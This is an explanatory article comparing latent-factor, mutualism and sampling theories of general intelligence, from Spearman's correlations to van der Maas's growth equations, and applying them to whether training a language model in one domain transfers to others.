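# Do capability gains spread across domains in AI training? Three theories of general intelligence compared

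## Why abilities correlate, and how an AI model is trained

When developers train an AI model in one subject, its scores in other subjects often change too. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 40.6 to 66.3 per cent on a mathematics test, and from 10.7 to 19.6 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

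The training may have strengthened a general ability that the model uses in every task, or skill in mathematics may improve skill in science. Both tests may instead depend on something more basic, such as carrying a chain of reasoning through to an answer that the marking program can read. The GPQA scores are a reason to take this last possibility seriously. GPQA offers four options per question, so blind guessing would score about 25 per cent, and the model scored below that both before and after training. It was probably failing to give any usable answer to many of the questions, and some of the nine-point gain may come from giving usable answers more often.

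People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have argued about why for more than a century. The latent-factor theory holds that one underlying variable causes all the scores. Mutualism holds that abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated because each helps the others grow. Sampling theory holds that each test draws on many small processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. All three theories can reproduce the scores of a group of adults tested once, but they make different predictions about what happens to other abilities when someone trains just one. Researchers can run that experiment repeatedly on copies of the same AI model.

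### The positive manifold and the general factor

A correlation, r, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is calculated from standard scores. A person's standard score, z, is how many standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) their score is above or below the group's average. The correlation is the average of the products of each person's two standard scores, or r = mean(z₁z₂). If people who are above average on one test are mostly above average on the other, most products are positive and so is r.

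In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between schoolboys' standings in different subjects. The top rows of the table below show these correlations for four subjects, and the bottom two rows show the results of a calculation explained under the table.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
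| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Weight in first principal component | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Loading (correlation with the component) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Every correlation is positive. Spearman found the same for musical talent and even for the ability to tell two nearly identical notes apart. That ability correlated 0.66 with classics and 0.45 with mathematics. He attributed these correlations to a function, or group of functions, common to all intellectual activities.

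Psychologists call the pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold. The finding is robust, but Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out that the strength of the correlations varies. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more closely with each other than either does with mental rotation, and tests correlate less closely among people of high ability than among people of low ability.

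The first principal component boils such a table down to one number per person. It is a weighted sum of the standard scores,

C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄,

and the analyst picks the weights that make C vary as much as possible from one pupil to the next, under the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. (Without that condition one could inflate C for ever by using bigger weights.) For Spearman's four subjects the weights come out nearly equal, so C is close to a plain average.

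The variance of a set of scores is the square of their standard deviation. The standard scores in each subject have a variance of 1, so the four subjects have a total variance of 4. The component C has a variance of 3.15, so it accounts for 79 per cent of the total. This means that one number per pupil captures 79 per cent of the differences between pupils across the four subjects, not that 79 per cent of any one pupil's ability is general.

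If k tests all correlate equally, at r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Setting r to 0.715, the average of the six correlations in the table, again gives 79 per cent. Four tests that did not correlate at all would still give 25 per cent, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

Human test batteries usually contain more tests, and more varied ones, than Spearman's four school subjects. In one set of Scottish results on eleven tests from a Wechsler battery, a standard IQ test for adults, the correlations average about 0.42 and the shortcut gives 47 per cent. The usual range is 40 to 50 per cent, though *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives an upper limit of 60.

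Most psychologists instead use factor analysis, which splits each score into a part due to a shared factor and a part specific to that test. The general factor it produces is called g. It is often numerically close to the first principal component, but the two methods rest on different assumptions about the world.

### g as a summary and g as a cause

The psychologists van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom set out those assumptions in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014). A principal component is a convenient total score whose structure comes from the data, and it explains nothing about them. A researcher who fits a factor model, by contrast, assumes that a real common cause produces the correlations and could in principle be found by other means, for instance in the brain.

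A good fit cannot show that the cause exists. Kovacs and Conway cite a 2004 mathematical result that a general factor necessarily follows whenever all the correlations in a table are positive. Finding g in a set of test scores is therefore a more sophisticated way of saying that the tests correlate. They accept that g "explains" the correlations statistically, but they say that stopping there gives only an illusion of explanation, because a psychological explanation would have to name the processes at work.

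Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of g as a cause, described it in 1998 as "a source of variance in performance". Kovacs and Conway instead call g a result and compare it to socioeconomic status. Researchers compute socioeconomic status from income, education and social standing, and nobody thinks that it causes a person's high income.

This dispute is nearly as old as g. Spearman's chief opponent, Godfrey Thomson, accepted factor analysis as description and doubted only the causal claims that others built on it, as Tredoux (2025) notes in *A Gaggle of Gs*. The dispute persists partly because "g" has two meanings. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical index, from theoretical g, the brain mechanism that is supposed to produce it. Researchers who study IQ batteries commonly conflate the two.

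When test batteries are diverse enough, the general factors extracted from them are practically identical. This agreement is consistent with a single real cause but doesn't establish one, because indices built from broad selections of correlated items will agree closely whatever produced the correlations. Kovacs and Conway, who reject g as a cause, cite the finding as a reason to think that IQ scores are not arbitrary.

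This distinction matters for training. Suppose a tutor raises one of Spearman's pupils by a full standard deviation in mathematics and changes nothing else. The pupil's C rises by 0.48, about a quarter of C's own standard deviation. So g as a summary has risen, but the pupil's French has not changed. If g is a cause and the tutor raises it, the pupil's French should improve too. A rise in an AI model's average score over many tests could likewise reflect gains on only some of the tests or a rise in a shared cause.

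### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of connected units with adjustable connection strengths called weights. Training changes the weights so that the outputs improve by some measure. The main stages described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) differ in what the model learns from.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. The result is called a base model. It has a great deal of knowledge but little or no practice at answering questions the way a user would want.

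Developers then refine the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on chosen examples of good answers or on material from a particular field. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the developers reward the better ones. The reward may come from human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

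Yang and colleagues used this last method. For each problem, the model wrote eight candidate answers and a program checked them. Training then adjusted the weights to make the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. If all eight answers are wrong, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works on things the model can already do at least occasionally, which makes it hard to tell a new ability from an old one that has become reliable. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had exposed their model to some science, and that training in other subjects helped activate that knowledge.

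Developers rarely publish their whole training process, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for one model family in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and briefly on long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger model. Fine-tuning, training on preferred and less preferred answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards took about nine more. Those last stages matter more than their length suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use.

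The institute also released the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Researchers can use them to find out when a skill appeared, or to start several different courses of training from the same point. Researchers measure skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. Ettinger and colleagues group their benchmarks into mathematics, reasoning, coding, following instructions, knowledge and chat.

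Benchmarks can mislead. Small models may score no better than chance on a hard benchmark, which hides any progress. Worse, the questions sometimes leak into the training data. Ettinger and colleagues warn that, in that case, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise a score as much as rewards for correct answers do. A skill may then seem to spread from one subject to another when the model has only partly memorized the answers.

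Transfer is a change in performance in one domain caused by training in another. In the simplest case, transfer from mathematics to biology is the biology score after training in mathematics minus the biology score before it. Transfer can be negative. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science and then on mathematics, the mathematics training cut its GPQA score from 38.3 to 25.4 per cent.

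### Differences between individuals and change within one

Spearman's correlations compare many pupils at one time, whereas transfer happens inside a single learner over time. That people who are good at mathematics tend to be good at languages does not by itself show that getting better at mathematics makes a person better at languages. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* attributes this kind of inference to the theory of general intelligence, which treats a quantity extracted from differences between people as something at work within each of them.

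Inferring how an individual changes from correlations between individuals can fail badly. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, give a familiar example. Faster people are often more accurate, yet any one person who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. The researchers found similar reversals in how brain activity relates to self-control, using brain scans of more than 4,000 children. A pattern found between individuals carries over to change within them only if every individual follows the same statistical model and the statistical properties of the process stay the same over time. AI models differ in size, design and training data, and training is meant to change the model, so neither condition is safe to assume.

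Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) examined how much this matters for g in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. They had 101 young adults do nine speed and memory tasks on about 100 days each, then computed the correlations between tasks across people and across each person's days. With nine tasks, the weights in the first component add up to 3 if every task counts equally, and to less if some count for little or pull the other way. The sum was 2.93 between people, which indicates a strong general component. Within people it averaged 2.08, and it fell to 1.06 after the researchers removed slow trends such as improvement with practice.

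The study shows that the structure between people is a poor guide to the structure within a person. It does not show that training one ability leaves the others unchanged, because day-to-day ups and downs are not the same as learning. The drop from 2.08 to 1.06 is also informative, because the participants practised all nine tasks, and scores that rise over the same months will correlate even if no task helps another. Checkpoints from pretraining have the same problem, since the model trains on text about many subjects at once and most of its scores go up.

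A correlation across models, then, is evidence about how models differ from one another. Some are larger or saw more data, and do better at most things. To find evidence of transfer, researchers have to change one model's training and see how its other scores change. AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can start several training runs from identical copies of a model. Yang and colleagues did this with four subjects, and the first GPQA scores in their four runs ranged from 8.1 to 10.7 per cent. A gap of two or three points between runs could therefore easily be noise, but a gain of nine points is harder to attribute to chance.

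## The latent-factor account: one common cause

Defenders of g as a cause think that some people have more of one general ability than others, and that this ability enters into every mental task. In modern notation, Spearman's version of the theory is a single equation for a person's standard score on a test:

z = λg + s

Here g is the person's level of general ability, expressed as a standard score. The loading, λ (lambda), is how strongly the test depends on g. The specific part, s, is everything else that affects the score, namely skills that only this test requires, luck and measurement error. Each person has one g for all tests and a different s for each test. The theory assumes that the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with each other.

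The correlation between two tests is the average of z₁z₂. Multiplying out the two equations gives four terms:

z₁z₂ = λ₁λ₂g² + λ₁gs₂ + λ₂gs₁ + s₁s₂

The average of g² is 1 because g is a standard score, and the other three terms average zero because of the assumption about the specific parts. So r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, and two tests correlate only to the extent that both depend on g.

Among pupils who all have the same g, the λg part of a given test score is the same, so their scores differ only in the specific parts, which are uncorrelated. Within this group, a pupil's French score doesn't help predict their mathematics score. The two scores correlate across the whole school because its pupils differ in g.

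Jensen (1998), in *The g Factor*, analyzed Spearman's data this way, using the four subjects in the earlier table plus music and pitch discrimination. The loadings range from 0.958 for classics to 0.646 for music. They differ from the earlier loadings on the first principal component, partly because a component mixes in each subject's specific part. French has a loading of 0.882, so classics and French should correlate at 0.958 × 0.882 = 0.845. The observed correlation is 0.83. Across the fifteen pairs, the largest error is 0.06 and the errors average almost zero. This is a good fit, though the analyst chose the six loadings to match the fifteen correlations.

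### The tetrad test

Spearman wanted a check that the theory could fail, and three tests are too few to provide one. Three tests give three correlations and three unknown loadings, so the formula λ₁ = √(r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃) usually gives loadings that fit exactly. In an example of Jensen's, correlations of 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35 give loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. An exact fit is impossible only when the correlations are too lopsided. Correlations of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, for example, would require a loading of 1.2, but a loading is a correlation and can't exceed 1.

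Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings. There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs. If every correlation is a product of loadings, then multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄ whichever way one splits them:

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

The difference between any two of these products is a tetrad difference, and apart from chance it should be zero. Spearman's four school subjects come fairly close:

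| Split | Product of the two correlations |
|---|---|
| Classics–French and English–mathematics | 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53 |
| Classics–English and French–mathematics | 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.52 |
| Classics–mathematics and French–English | 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47 |

Jensen considers departures of this size small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 22 boys. That is fair, but a sample that small was unlikely to contradict the theory even if the theory was false. An observed correlation of 0.67 in a group of 22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.85. Even with thousands of pupils, the test could have counted against a single factor but not established one, because, as Thomson replied, many small overlapping causes can also make the tetrad differences vanish.

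Larger batteries of tests counted against the theory, at least in its original form. By 1911 the psychologist Cyril Burt had found that results on many different tests formed clusters. Arithmetic tests and verbal tests each correlated more closely among themselves than with the other kind, so g could not account for everything that tests in a cluster shared. Spearman had found a mild case of this in 1904. Two Latin exercises correlated at 0.66 and two French ones at 0.71, but the Latin exercises correlated with the French ones at only 0.59 on average. He calculated that what the Latin exercises had in common correlated at 0.86 with what the French ones had in common, whereas the figure would have been 1 if g were all that either pair shared.

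Spearman's first response was to treat very similar tests as one test. By 1927 he had reluctantly accepted group factors, which are abilities that some tests share but not all. Modern versions of the theory add a term for them:

z = λg + γf + s

Here f is the person's level on the group factor, and γ (gamma) is the test's loading on it. The American psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 460 data sets and arranged abilities in three levels, with narrow skills at the bottom, group factors in the middle and g at the top. In this model, holding g fixed removes the correlations between tests from different groups, but not those within a group. The modern theory is more realistic but harder to refute, since an analyst can often account for a correlation that doesn't fit by adding another group factor.

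### Evidence for a single g

If g is one real quantity, it should not matter much which tests a psychologist uses to measure it. Spearman called this the indifference of the indicator, and thought that even ridiculous tests would work if they correlated with g strongly enough. This works because when scores are averaged, the g in each one adds up while the specific parts tend to cancel. If every test has a loading of 0.7, meaning that it correlates at 0.7 with g, the average of ten tests correlates with g at 0.95. Two averages of ten tests each, with no test in common, correlate with each other at 0.91.

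Real batteries behave much like this. In a 1987 experiment that Jensen describes, Robert Thorndike built six batteries of eight tests each from a pool of US Air Force tests. He added each of 17 further tests to every battery in turn and calculated its g loading there. The loadings from different batteries correlated with each other at 0.85 on average. *Still just 1 g* (2008) compared the general factors from five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. All the correlations were at least 0.95, except those involving a narrow test made up of four similar reasoning tasks. The lowest of those was 0.77. Jensen interprets disagreements between batteries as sampling error around a true g, but, as explained earlier, close agreement does not establish a common cause.

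Defenders of g also point to what it predicts outside of tests. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) reviews evidence that general mental ability predicts the level of occupation people reach, and how well they perform in it, better than any other ability or trait and better than job experience. Linda Gottfredson, a prominent defender of g, argued that it matters in so many jobs because it is the ability to deal with complexity, which most work and much of daily life involve.

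School and work are imperfect tests of this idea because both reward learning and depend on social background. Krolo and Bates (2026), in *Bright people know more about wine*, therefore looked at knowledge that most people have no outside incentive to acquire. They gave 525 participants a short intelligence test and a test of wine knowledge adapted from an international wine qualification. People who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence scored, on average, 0.31 standard deviations higher in wine knowledge. The association remained after they controlled for whether people worked with wine, and it was stronger among those who did. People who drank more wine also knew more about it, but drinking more did not significantly change the effect of intelligence.

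Krolo and Bates take this as support for the view that g is a general capacity to acquire knowledge. The stronger association among wine professionals fits that view well, since a faster learner should gain more from the same exposure. But the study measured people only once, and a large vocabulary and a good memory for facts could both help someone learn about wine without sharing a common cause. An IQ score can predict a great deal even if it only summarizes separate abilities like these.

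### Why abilities grow together

Applied to one person over time, the simple equation becomes

change in z = λ × (change in g) + change in s,

with z measured on a scale that stays fixed as the person grows. When a child's g rises, every ability rises with it, in proportion to its loading. With the loadings from Spearman's data, a rise of half a standard deviation in g would raise classics by 0.48 and music by 0.32. Lessons in a single subject may raise only that subject's specific part.

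On this account, the abilities have no direct effect on one another. If a child's reading and arithmetic improve in the same year, it is because g improved, not because reading more made the child better at arithmetic. Testing this claim takes studies that follow the same children for years.

### Candidates for the cause

Spearman suggested that g was mental energy. He compared it to a supply of power that a person can direct to any task, and specific abilities to the engines that use it. He speculated about the electrical potential of nerve cells, the blood supply to the brain and the energy released from nutrients, but never committed to any of them. He had no way to measure this energy separately from the test scores, so the idea was only a metaphor.

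Processing speed is easier to measure. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton tested reaction times and found little connection with intellectual distinction, but his measurements were noisy. Jensen gives their reliability, the correlation between two measurements of the same thing, as only 0.18, so they could not have correlated above √0.18 = 0.42 with anything. Galton's result therefore doesn't rule speed out. Spearman's later findings count more against it. The tests with the highest g loadings involved reasoning about relations, such as completing a pattern of shapes (0.94) or a series (0.87). Crossing out numbers quickly had a loading of 0.12, and tapping speed 0.24. Some of these quick tasks depend on hand movement as much as on thinking, but their low loadings suggest that being fast at simple tasks is not enough.

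Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, fits the reasoning tests better. But it doesn't easily explain why vocabulary tests, which require little more than recalling what a word means, have some of the highest g loadings. One possible explanation is that people with better reasoning and memory have learned more words over the years. In *More than “just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) consider the direct evidence for this explanation weak and propose two general factors instead. One is a real cause, a cluster that includes working memory, abstract reasoning and the executive functions that control attention. The other is only a summary of many processes involved in acquiring knowledge. So even researchers who accept a causal g disagree about whether it accounts for the whole positive manifold.

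Neural efficiency is the idea that some brains process signals faster or with less effort. It is close to Jensen's view, and researchers have looked for it in brain waves and the brain's glucose use. Many biological measures correlate with intelligence. For brain size, a cruder measure, Tredoux gives a correlation of about 0.4 among adults, which would account for 16 per cent of the variance in scores. A correlation that size would be unsurprising if brain size were one of dozens of influences.

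More than a century after Spearman's paper, psychologists have not agreed on any of these as the single cause. Spearman's reply, which Jensen quotes, was that he had defined g "by site rather than by nature", meaning that g is whatever the tests have in common, even if we don't know what that is. Gregor Mendel's work offers some support for this approach, since he inferred units of heredity from counts of pea plants long before anyone knew about DNA. But Mendel's theory predicted particular ratios that could easily have turned out otherwise. Spearman's comparable prediction, that the tetrad differences would vanish, failed in larger batteries. So the lack of an identified cause does not refute g, but the theory has less support than Mendel's had.

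### Loss and compute as a model's g

In a language model, the counterpart of g would be a single variable that determines all the model's skills. This is only an analogy, but AI researchers have proposed variables that could fill the role, such as pretraining loss. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss measures how badly the model predicts.

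The main case for loss comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks, including trivia, reading comprehension, school examinations and mathematics problems. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. Across the checkpoints of three long training runs, the correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.83 on Chinese mathematics problems to −0.99 on English trivia. On the four hardest benchmarks, all the models stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

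So once the loss is known, a model's size adds almost nothing to the prediction. Spearman's equation would also require that, among models with equal loss, those slightly better at mathematics be no better than the rest at history. Du and colleagues claim their result only for models with the same training text, design and way of dividing text into tokens.

A deeper problem with treating loss as a cause is that it is an average over text on every subject, much as the component C was a weighted sum of Spearman's school subjects. A model that improved only at predicting chemistry papers would have a slightly lower loss but no better French. Loss may therefore correspond to g as a summary of abilities rather than as their cause.

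Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a more plausible cause because developers decide it in advance. Effective compute adjusts that number for methods that get more out of each operation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, comes close to drawing the parallel with g. When researchers apply psychology's factor models to benchmark scores, they tend to find one dominant factor, which Kearns argues is largely a proxy for model size. He regards this as a flaw in the method rather than a discovery of a general ability. In the statistical model he prefers, size influences several distinct capabilities, which produce the scores together with some measurement error.

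Other results also suggest that compute is not the only cause. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that models trained with similar amounts of compute still differ substantially in how well they reason, follow instructions and answer specialist questions. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) explains benchmark scores by a small set of abilities that grow with scale. Its results support separate patterns for different skills rather than one law for all of them.

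A single number can nevertheless go a long way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α plays a part similar to a loading. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 per cent. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for 81 per cent of the variance on average. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and say outright that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities. The errors bear them out. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. If C were the only thing the benchmarks shared,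 the errors would not follow the developer in this way. They look more like Burt's clusters of arithmetic and verbal tests.

Developers can change compute directly, which psychologists cannot do with g. When developers increase compute, loss falls predictably and scores on many benchmarks rise. But extra pretraining compute usually means a larger model, more text on every subject, or both. Compute is therefore a common cause in roughly the way a longer school day is. Pupils who spend more hours on every subject will improve in all of them, whether or not learning one helps with the others.

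## Mutualism: abilities that help each other grow

Learning one thing often helps with another. A child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies for solving problems, and good strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. Language and thinking support each other similarly. Mutualism is the theory that this kind of help is enough to make abilities correlate, even if they have no common cause.

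Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues borrowed the idea from ecology in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). They imagine a survey of several small lakes that measures water quality and the number and variety of plants and animals, and finds that lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on all of them. A factor analysis would find a general factor, and one could look for the lake's equivalent of mental energy. But ecologists already have another explanation. The species affect one another, so an advantage in one part of the system spreads to the rest. The comparison is loose, since real lakes contain a lot of competition and would not show a simple positive manifold, but it does show that a general factor need not have a single cause.

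### The growth equation

The model gives each person a set of W abilities, such as memory, perception and reasoning. The level of ability number i is xᵢ. On its own, an ability grows according to the logistic equation that ecologists use for animal populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ)

The left side is how fast the ability is growing. The growth rate, a, determines how steeply it grows, and the resource limit, K, determines where it stops. When x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the ability grows faster as it gets larger. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops, so the curve is S-shaped. Van der Maas and colleagues think of K mainly as a biological constraint, such as the speed of nerve cells or the size of the brain systems that an ability depends on.

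Mutualism adds a second term for the help that an ability gets from the others:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ

The sum runs over all the other abilities. Each Mᵢⱼ is a coupling, which measures how strongly the level of ability j speeds the growth of ability i. The couplings form a table, M, with a row and a column for every ability. They need not be symmetrical. For example, vocabulary might help reasoning more than reasoning helps vocabulary. In the basic model everyone has the same couplings, but people differ in their growth rates, resource limits and starting levels.

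Collecting the terms makes it easier to see what the couplings do:

dxᵢ/dt = (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) × (Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ)

The last bracket is the distance between the ability's present level and its ceiling, Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. An isolated ability has a fixed ceiling of Kᵢ, but with positive couplings the ceiling rises as the other abilities grow. Suppose sixteen abilities each have a K of 3 and every coupling is 0.05. When all sixteen have reached 3, the other fifteen raise each ability's ceiling by 15 × 0.05 × 3 = 2.25, to 5.25, so it keeps growing.

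### Three simulated populations

To find out whether this could produce a positive manifold, van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. They drew every growth rate at random from a distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The resource limits had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the starting levels were all close to 0.05. They let the abilities grow until they stopped changing, and then analysed the final levels as if they were test scores. They repeated this with different assumptions about the limits and the couplings:

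| Resource limits | Couplings | Correlations between abilities | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | All 0 | Around 0 | None |
| Correlated at 0.5 | All 0 | Around 0.5 | One |
| Uncorrelated | All 0.05 | Around 0.5 | One |

The population with correlated limits represents the latent-factor account. People with a high limit for one ability tend to have high limits for the others, as they would if all the abilities depended on one biological resource. In the population with couplings, each person's sixteen limits are independent random numbers, yet the scores still have the features psychologists usually attribute to g. All the correlations are positive, a single factor fits them well, and every ability has a high loading on that factor.

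The mutualism model shows that a positive manifold can arise without a common cause if abilities help each other grow, but not that it arises this way in people.

### Where the abilities settle

Growth stops when every ability has reached its ceiling. The steady state is therefore

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If every K is 3 and every coupling is 0.05, all sixteen abilities end at the same level x, where x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x, or x = 3 + 0.75x. Solving this gives x = 12, which is four times the level each ability would reach without the others.

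Adding up the help in rounds gives the same number. An ability gets 3 from its own resources. The other fifteen also get 3 each from theirs, which adds 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 to the first ability. The others gain 2.25 each in the same way, which adds another 0.75 × 2.25 = 1.69. The series 3 + 2.25 + 1.69 + 1.27 + … adds up to 12.

For W abilities with the same limit K and the same coupling m, the steady state is

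x = K / (1 − (W − 1)m)

The amplification factor, 1/(1 − (W − 1)m), is how many times higher the abilities end than they would in isolation.

A similar calculation explains the correlations. Suppose now that the limits differ, and let S be the sum of one person's sixteen limits and T the sum of their sixteen final levels. With every coupling at 0.05, the steady state for one ability is 1.05xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.05T. Adding up all sixteen of these equations gives T = 4S, and so

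xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2S) / 1.05

Every ability contains the same S, so someone whose limits are slightly high on average will do better at everything. The standard deviation across people is 0.5 for Kᵢ and 0.4 for 0.2S, so the individual and shared parts matter about equally. The exact correlation between any two abilities is 0.51, which matches the simulation.

S looks a lot like g, since it is one number per person that affects every ability. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that S is not a single underlying variable. One person may have a high total because of exceptional limits for memory, another because of exceptional limits for language, and a third because none of their limits is low. If they are right, the brain contains no single quantity for researchers to find, which would explain why researchers have not agreed on one. But a single cause that is hard to measure would also explain the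 lack of agreement.

The table below applies these formulas to sixteen abilities at different strengths of coupling.

| Coupling | Amplification factor | Final level if K = 3 | Correlation between abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.07 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 12 | 0.51 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 30 | 0.87 |
| 0.065 | 40 | 120 | 0.99 |

As the coupling approaches 1/15, or about 0.067, the amplification factor goes to infinity. At exactly 1/15, the fifteen other abilities together raise an ability's ceiling by an amount equal to its own present level, x. The ceiling is then K + x, always K above the ability's present level, so the ability never reaches it. With stronger couplings, the gap widens as the abilities grow. The ecologist Robert May called this runaway growth an "orgy of mutual benefaction". It is obviously unrealistic, and van der Maas and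 colleagues keep their couplings below the threshold. They also cite later work in which a tiny amount of random environmental noise prevents it.

The threshold for W abilities is 1/(W − 1), so a mind with 101 equally coupled abilities would need couplings below 0.01 to stay under it. Just under the threshold, a small increase in coupling greatly raises every ability, which is why mutualism matters for whether capability can jump suddenly and broadly.

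In the table, correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, which are typical of human test batteries, require a coupling between about 0.042 and 0.053. Slightly weaker couplings would make the positive manifold faint, and slightly stronger ones would make each person almost equally good at everything. The theory's weakness is that it does not explain why human development should fall within such a narrow range. The range might be wider in a more realistic model, since real couplings are unlikely to be equal and real tests contain measurement error.

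### Uneven and negative couplings

Equal couplings produce a single factor, but real tests also form clusters, as Burt found with arithmetic and verbal tests. To reproduce these clusters, van der Maas and colleagues divided the sixteen abilities into four groups of four and set the couplings to 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. Models with one, two or three factors no longer fitted the simulated scores, but a model with four did. The four factors correlated with one another, and a single general factor accounted for those correlations, as in the hierarchy that Carroll found in human data.

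In the steady-state equation, abilities in the same group get more of their help from the same sources, so they correlate at about 0.25, compared with 0.13 for abilities in different groups. These correlations are weaker than those in most human test batteries, but stronger couplings would raise them. Removing the links between groups would leave four independent sets of abilities and no g.

Some abilities may also hinder each other, since time spent mastering chess, for example, can't be spent on something else. To allow for this, Van der Maas and colleagues drew the couplings at random, keeping the average at 0.05 while increasing the spread. When the standard deviation reached 0.06, about a fifth of the couplings were negative. The average correlation hardly changed and the positive manifold remained, but the correlations became more uneven and required more factors to describe. Two abilities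 that hinder each other can still correlate positively if the same other abilities help both.

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a sparse set of weak links between abilities is enough for mutualism. The theory can therefore survive a good deal of evidence that particular skills do not help each other. This matters, in their view, because transfer between abilities is often weak and limited to closely related ones.

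It also makes the theory harder to test. Sixteen abilities have 240 possible couplings but only 120 correlations, so an analyst who could choose every coupling freely could fit almost anything. The 2006 paper acknowledges this problem and proposes restricting the couplings in advance, ideally using experiments that change one ability and measure the effect on another.

Uneven couplings also make g loadings harder to interpret, because we can't infer from a high loading which abilities drive the growth of the rest. In one simulation by van der Maas and colleagues, one ability strongly helped all the others. In another, all the others strongly helped that ability. It had the highest g loading both times. Vocabulary's puzzlingly high loading may therefore arise because vocabulary benefits from many other abilities as it grows.

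### Why early scores predict later ones poorly

In a classic 1949 study, the psychologist Nancy Bayley found almost no correlation between children's test performance in their first three years and their performance at 18. The correlation rose during childhood and was quite high from age 11.

The growth equation reproduces this pattern. While an ability is still tiny, it grows at a rate of about ax, so its level depends almost entirely on its starting level and its growth rate, a. The steady-state equation contains only the limits and the couplings, so a child's early growth is a poor predictor of their final level. Later in development, the limits and couplings also affect the speed of growth, and scores predict the final level better.

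This success is not evidence for mutualism over g. The same thing happened in the simulated population with correlated limits and no couplings, because logistic growth produces it. Tests for infants also measure different things from tests for adults, which could lower the correlation whichever theory is right.

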